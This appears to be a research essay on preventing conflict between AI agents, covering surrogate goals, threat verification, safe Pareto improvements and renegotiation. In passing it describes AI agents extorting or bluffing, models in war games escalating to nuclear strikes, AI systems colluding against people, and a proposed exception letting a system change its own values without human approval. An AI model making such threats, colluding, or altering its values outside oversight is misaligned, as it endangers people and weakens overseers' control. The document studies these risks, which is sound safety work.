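| Fine-tuning an agent to have a surrogate goal | Redirects them at something harmless | Limits the damage if bargaining fails | Tested in written scenarios |
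| Interpretability tools that reveal commitments | Makes them more believable | Makes promises more believable | Proposed for this use |
| Software that keeps an agent's demands separate from a procedure for renegotiating them | Shows that the demands are not final | Gives clashing demands a second chance | Proposed |
| Handing decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal | Redirects them at something harmless | Limits the damage if bargaining fails | Proposed |
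| Handing decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory | Could make it resist threats or always carry them out | Makes it easier to predict | Proposed |
| Norms of impartial bargaining in an auditable model specification | Rules out one-sided demands | Helps both sides settle on the same split | Specifications exist, but checks are incomplete |

The most developed of these is the surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business. If Bob's agent cares as much about Alice burning 100 dollars as about the advertisements, she can threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success.

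The researchers tried to build such agents and tested them on 101 scenarios. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning it on examples worked much better, as did a three-step procedure. The model first decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites the message, replacing that threat with the ordinary threat it stands in for. The model then responds in a fresh copy of the conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior.

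The experiments measured how the threatened agent responds, but the idea also requires Alice to trust that Bob's agent cares equally about both threats. If she cannot check this, she has no reason to switch to the harmless threat. So this tool for reducing the harm from threats depends on the ability to verify, which may arrive after the ability to threaten.

### Agents too complex to verify

The power to verify may never fully catch up with the power to threaten. Clifton warns that if a complex AGI civilisation disclosed its willingness to fight, its rival might still be unable to tell whether the disclosure was genuine. If agents become more complicated as fast as they become better at inspecting each other, each new generation could be as hard to verify as the last.

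Even very simple programs face limits on what they can prove. Duclaux and colleagues study a program that cooperates only if it can find a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. They match it against an opponent that cooperates unless it finds evidence that it is facing one particular rival. This opponent would cooperate with the first program. But to establish this, the first program must find a short proof that the opponent's search will find nothing, and proving that a search fails can take more work than the search itself. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If none exists, the first program does not cooperate, even though its opponent would.

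However, a rival does not always have to understand the whole agent. In the joint venture, it could check the terms of the deposit without knowing how the agent thinks. A simple device like this works if it controls everything that matters. That may be true of a sum of money, but an agent with many ways to attack cannot easily put them all under one device's control, and it needs only one of them to make a threat.

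If complex agents remain hard to interpret, the power to threaten could permanently exceed the power to verify in the most serious disputes. Risk might not fall after the middle stretch, and the future would look more like the forecast of deliberate conflict. But bargains do not require perfect verification. In the disarmament example, A needed to be 83 percent sure of B, and B 75 percent sure of A. Better but imperfect checks might provide that much confidence.

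### Who will pay for which ability

Commerce is the main reason to think that verification could come first. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe agents with access to a bank account or that negotiate supply contracts. Firms will want to know that the agents they deal with keep their promises, and sellers who can prove that their agents do should win business. Few legitimate customers would pay for an agent that is good at extortion.

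Capable models also seem to use outside enforcement well. *CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, each with added mechanisms to encourage cooperation. According to *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), contracts and mediators worked particularly well among the capable models. Firms can rely on courts and trading platforms to enforce contracts without anyone having to read an agent's weights.

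That could also slow the development of deeper checks. If courts are good enough for business, firms may never pay for the kind of verification that rival states or criminals would need. Any tool that lets an agent prove it will keep a promise could also let it prove it will carry out a threat.

Military demand could favour the power to threaten over the power to verify. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that nuclear states may have some incentive to automate their launch systems, and they cite two analysts who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need its own Dead Hand. Armed forces also have good reasons to refuse inspection, since it could expose flaws to an opponent. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, many players who could exploit a flaw in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 percent of the groups with such an advantage launched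 a nuclear attack.

China, France, Britain and the United States have made policy commitments to limit the role of AI in nuclear command. Public reaction might also deter a government from making explicit nuclear threats, since such threats made the British public more willing to spend on defence and less willing to disarm.

On present evidence, simple threats look likely to come first in disputes that no court can settle, while verification may lead in ordinary trade. The case for this rests more on how little a threat requires than on any measured trend. Several observations could change the picture:

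- Verification would be ahead if agents from rival developers made valuable deals after inspecting each other, with no court or platform to enforce them.
- A convincing laboratory test would ask one model to predict from another's weights whether it will keep a promise in an unfamiliar situation, after the second model's developer has tried to hide an exception.
- Threats would be ahead if victims began paying agents that their owners could no longer recall, or if a nuclear state announced that a computer would decide on retaliation.
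- Researchers could also give successive generations of models the same tools for binding themselves and inspecting each other, and record whether successful extortion or reliable peace deals appear first.

The first kind of evidence will probably be easier to find than the third, because firms have reason to advertise trustworthy agents and victims of extortion often have reason to keep quiet.

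## When work to reduce conflict pays off

The four forecasts differ on which kinds of work would be most useful and when they would need to be done. Later AI systems may be better at this work, so the forecasts also differ on how much of it people need to do themselves.

### What each forecast recommends

If conflict fades as systems improve, making systems more reliable helps most, and does so immediately. In the bond sale, an agent that stopped to ask what the burst of orders meant would have prevented the collapse. This work would become less valuable over time, because more capable systems would make few such mistakes and find their own ways to prove their strength and keep their promises.

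Making agents more reliable does little to stop those that risk conflict on purpose. If conflict becomes deliberate, the most useful work is on what agents demand when they bargain, when they make binding commitments, and what they do if their demands clash. This work has to be ready before agents commit. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each rewrite themselves to punish a different kind of bully, and after that neither can use a better theory of fairness.

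If accidents persist, safeguards remain useful. The most durable ones limit the damage from a mistake without anyone having to predict it, such as a cap on how many bonds an agent can sell in an hour. A cap also helps against an opponent that searches for weak points, because it applies whichever flaw the opponent finds. Training the agent to misread situations less often only makes that search take longer.

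If the middle stretch is the most dangerous, the priority is to keep early mistakes from becoming disasters.

- An agent with revocable commitments can lower a demand when it learns that a venture is worth less than it thought. Promises of peace are different, because a treaty that either side can cancel at will reassures nobody. Demands should therefore lapse quickly, while promises not to attack should last.
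- Crisis communication lets an agent report an accident before its rival retaliates. No model in Payne's games used this chance, and a rival might not have believed a habitual bluffer. The message would need support, such as records that a third party can check.
- Owners can limit the threats that agents make on their behalf. Suppose the models in Payne's games had needed a person's approval for any move beyond a direct nuclear threat. An accident could still have turned that threat into several tactical strikes, but not into full nuclear war.

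These recommendations follow from the forecasts, and no single author makes all of them.

### The best project depends on when it will be ready

The three-part risk model can show how priorities change as capabilities grow. This example uses the earlier values, *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.5, and assumes that AI systems spend equal time at each level of capability. If the rise from *c* = 0 to *c* = 1 takes one unit of time, adding up each kind of risk over that period gives the following damage.

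| Source of damage | Risk at capability *c* | Whole climb | Second half | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 0.1(1 − *c*) | 0.050 | 0.0125 | 0.003 |
| Botched threats | 0.4*c*(1 − *c*) | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Accepted risk | 0.2*c* | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.044 |
| Accepted risk as a share of the total | | 46% | 62% | 76% |

If both are ready at the start, a reliability project that halves both kinds of error prevents more damage than a bargaining project that halves accepted risk (0.058 against 0.050). If both are ready only at the halfway point, the bargaining project prevents more (0.0375 against 0.023). The order switches early, at about *c* = 0.16. Because research takes years, a project's value depends on how much damage will be left to prevent when it is finished, not on which kind of conflict is common when it begins.

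Accepted risk also continues after systems reach full capability. If they take ten years to get there and stay there for ten more, accepted risk accounts for 72 percent of the damage over the twenty years.

These results change if progress is uneven. If systems gain their full power to threaten by the halfway point while errors decline at the original pace, damage in the first half of capability growth rises by about 60 percent, so every kind of work becomes more urgent. If errors instead vanish by the halfway point, a reliability project that arrives then has no errors left to prevent. If systems pass through the second half three times as fast as the first, accepted risk falls to 37 percent of the total, which favors reliability work.

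Early lock-in has the sharpest effect. Suppose systems settle how they bargain at *c* = 0.3 and nobody can change it afterwards. A bargaining project that is ready by then prevents 0.0455, but one that arrives a little later prevents nothing. Three-quarters of the accepted damage comes in the second half of the rise in capability, after the chance to prevent it has passed. Researchers who expect to miss the deadline would do better to work on reliability.

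### When conflict needs work of its own

Ordinary research on capabilities and alignment might prevent conflict without work aimed specifically at conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, gives two conditions that must both hold for conflict-specific work to add anything.

Work to reduce conflict pays off under certain conditions, one of which is that AGIs will not always avoid destructive conflict by themselves. They may prefer fighting to any settlement, or they may become able to fight before they become able to avoid fighting. The optimistic forecast is that this problem will not last.

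The other condition concerns intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its overseers want. Conflict-specific work is useful only if intent alignment is not enough, or not needed, to prevent the conflict.

Alignment would not be enough if well-meaning systems could still get into conflicts that their overseers would reject on reflection. An aligned system might lock in a design that leaves it unable to prove it will keep its promises. Or a catastrophe might leave overseers unable to correct a system that has misunderstood them.

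Work to reduce conflict could pay off even without alignment if people could make a misaligned system less prone to conflict. Developers might do this by not rewarding agents for outscoring each other, since such rewards can teach spite. They would not have to predict the system's eventual goal, because an agent can gain by harming its rival whatever either of them wants.

Neither argument covers an owner who orders an unjustified attack. That problem lies in the owner's motives, which better bargaining skills would not change.

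Even if both conditions hold, alignment research could still be the better use of effort. Clifton and colleagues expect most disagreement to be about quantities, such as how likely the conflicts are and how much a particular project would reduce them. They also mention that AI systems which cooperate better with each other could collude against people.

They tentatively favor research on bargaining advice that would keep aligned systems from locking in catastrophic decisions, and on where spite and similar preferences come from. In Clifton's terms, the aim is to start early systems in a "basin of attraction" of good bargaining. These systems would not have to bargain perfectly, provided they were cautious enough to notice and correct their mistakes before making binding commitments.

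### Why abler bargainers may not be enough

Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that developers cannot safely leave this problem to their AI systems. In his view, even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of resolving the Cuban missile crisis.

His reason is that two intelligent parties can still use different reasonable standards. They may have different ideas of a fair split, or start from different assumptions about each other, so that one side mistakes a serious threat for a bluff. A neural network's assumptions could depend on its random starting weights or on the opponents it met in training. When different companies train their systems separately, the training may never push those systems to become compatible.

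Torges compares this with differences between human cultures. In the ultimatum game, average offers by Western students were usually 42 to 48 percent, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Most studies also find that people cooperate less across cultures than within one. Torges treats this as weak evidence, because distrust of strangers could have the same effect.

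Two AI systems that try to agree on a standard before they bargain will have to bargain over the standard too, because each standard favors one of them. That earlier bargain needs its own standard, and Torges describes the incompatibility problem as recurring at every level.

He thinks developers are better placed to agree because they know less about who will gain. In the earlier dispute over 100 hours of computing time, for example, the agent that could use all the hours gets 50 under the Nash solution and about 67 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and the other agent gets the rest. Suppose two developers choose a standard before they know whose system will be able to use all the hours. If each has an even chance, each expects 50 hours under either standard, so they can agree on one by tossing a coin. Once it is clear which system can use them all, that system gets about 17 more hours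 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than under the Nash solution, and the other gets about 17 fewer.

Human biases may also help. Torges expects people to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting the best possible deal, and he thinks AI systems are less likely to share this tendency.

One objection is that capable agents might reason together until they found a standard both could accept. Torges grants that many might do so but sees no guarantee that training will select for this habit. He also doesn't claim that developers will succeed. In a close race, each may commit to its own standard before seeing the other's choice. A developer could also lose its useful ignorance of which standard will favor it if its own models can forecast this.

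Torges suggests that developers test their systems against one another in tournaments before release. Requiring each new system to work well with those already in use would push later developers to adapt to the first, but would also give every developer a reason to release early. Developers could avoid the problem by building one joint system. Torges would prefer this in principle but suspects that separate, compatible systems would be easier to arrange, since a developer that broke an agreement to make its system compatible would harm itself.

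### Improving the outcome without agreeing on what is fair

Safe Pareto improvements can avoid the problem Torges describes, because the parties don't have to agree on a fair split. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in a 2022 paper. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates it with a version of Chicken.

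| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the improved game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

The players could agree to toss a coin for who swerves, which would give each of them 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 without the toss and refuses it. They may also claim to expect this when they don't, to get a better deal.

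In the improved game, each player instead writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. Both have committed beforehand to act on the papers in a way that turns every original payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5. Every combination of choices leaves at least one player better off than in the original game and neither worse off. They can therefore accept the new game even if they disagree about how the original would have gone.

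The extra points come from a third move that only the second player has, which is to concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 points and the second player none. Nobody would concede without getting something back, but the total of 8 is more than the 6 points the players can otherwise share at best. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives back 3, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they leave it to chance whether both really dare or both swerve.

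Unlike the unreliable fallback in the joint venture, the new game does not reward boldness. In the original game, daring is the better choice only if the chance that the other player dares is below one in six. If an outsider made the crash milder, at −2 instead of −9, and changed nothing else, daring would be the better choice whenever that chance was below 40 percent. In the symmetric equilibrium, both players would dare in 16 percent of games instead of about 3 percent, and the average payoff would fall from 2.7 to 2.2.

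The improved game also halves the loss from a crash, but it halves the reward for daring too. A player who dares gains 1 point instead of 2 if the other player swerves, and loses 5 points instead of 10 if the other player also dares. The dividing line stays at one in six, and the average payoff rises to 3.8.

The argument assumes that players will treat games with the same strategic structure in the same way and can make binding joint commitments. Not every game can be improved like this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that, in randomly generated games, improvements are much more common when players can pay each other. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result, an improvement exists in almost any game in which one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss.

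### Keeping demands the same

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. In the earlier example, Bob's agent takes Alice's threat to burn money as seriously as her threat to run hostile advertisements, so she has no reason to demand more. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this doesn't leave Alice worse off, whereas an agent that refused every threat would. Bob also doesn't need to estimate how likely Alice is to threaten him, which he would have to do if he offered to pay her to leave him alone.

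If the two threats work equally well, however, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so DiGiovanni suggests making the agent slightly more responsive to it. For example, the agent might respond to 100 dollars of burning as it would to 101 dollars of advertising. A bigger difference could make up for any doubts Alice has about whether the surrogate goal is genuine, but it would also let her demand a little more.

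Agents can also agree to fight less destructively. For example, they can bargain as before but accept the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a broader method called renegotiation, in which programs replace a failed bargain with an outcome that is better for both.

In DiGiovanni's example, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor system. One demands a 50 percent share for its values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they make the same incompatible demands, but each adds a clause saying that if the other has a similar clause, they will fight for control without doomsday devices. They still fight, but the fight does less damage.

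An agent that knows about this clause may demand 90 percent instead of 80, because failure would now do less harm. Its counterpart can guard against this by offering the milder fight only to agents that have not raised their demands, but it then has to verify what the other agent would have demanded without the clause.

DiGiovanni considers two definitions of an unchanged demand. Under the first, an agent must demand the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part. Under the second, it must demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part. An agent that always demands 60 percent, but would have demanded 50 percent with that knowledge, meets the first definition but not the second. It is still unclear which definition a cautious counterpart would insist on.

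Agents might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, since one may help Alice more and another may help Bob more. They would then face a smaller version of the bargaining problem. The 2024 work on renegotiation gives conditions under which agents avoid this, but it assumes that they commit at the same time and don't expect others to bargain harder against agents that use renegotiation.

### What can wait for better advisers

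If safe Pareto improvements are useful, capable AI systems may adopt them without any help, and DiGiovanni agrees that this is likely. Future AI advisers might also do the remaining research much faster than people can, with direct knowledge of the systems that will bargain. Tests on today's models may reveal little about those systems. Acting early is also risky, because a rule that people write now might be the bad commitment they wanted to prevent. An aligned adviser would do better to check with its overseers before taking any irreversible step.

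Clifton and colleagues accept part of this case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022). They would let aligned assistants handle the questions that can wait, and concentrate on how people should use those assistants. This works only if the important choices are still open when the assistants arrive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of research achieves one unit of progress today and ten units once good advisers exist. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that AI systems will have made their crucial commitments by then, in which case the later research achieves nothing. A year of research saved for later is then worth 8 units on average, so most of the research should wait. But if a year of work today could cut the chance of early commitments to 5 percent, that average would rise to 9.5 units.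 The gain of 1.5 units is more than the one unit that a year of ordinary research would achieve today.

AI systems may also become able to give good advice on bargaining later than on other subjects. DiGiovanni reports that current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. People would also need to recognise bad advice, which is hard when the arguments are conceptual and can't be quickly tested by experiment. The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing a benchmark to find out which parts of this research it can trust AI systems to do.

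A sensible rule could accidentally prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid a system to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve the change. The developers could have allowed an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans.

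The order of decisions may also matter. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares whether others carry out threats against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. An agent that sets its demands before it adopts the goal lacks that reason and might ask for more. Its rivals may then refuse to use harmless threats. If DiGiovanni is right, agents would have to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitment, and developers could not leave this step to an adviser that arrives after their systems have begun to make demands.
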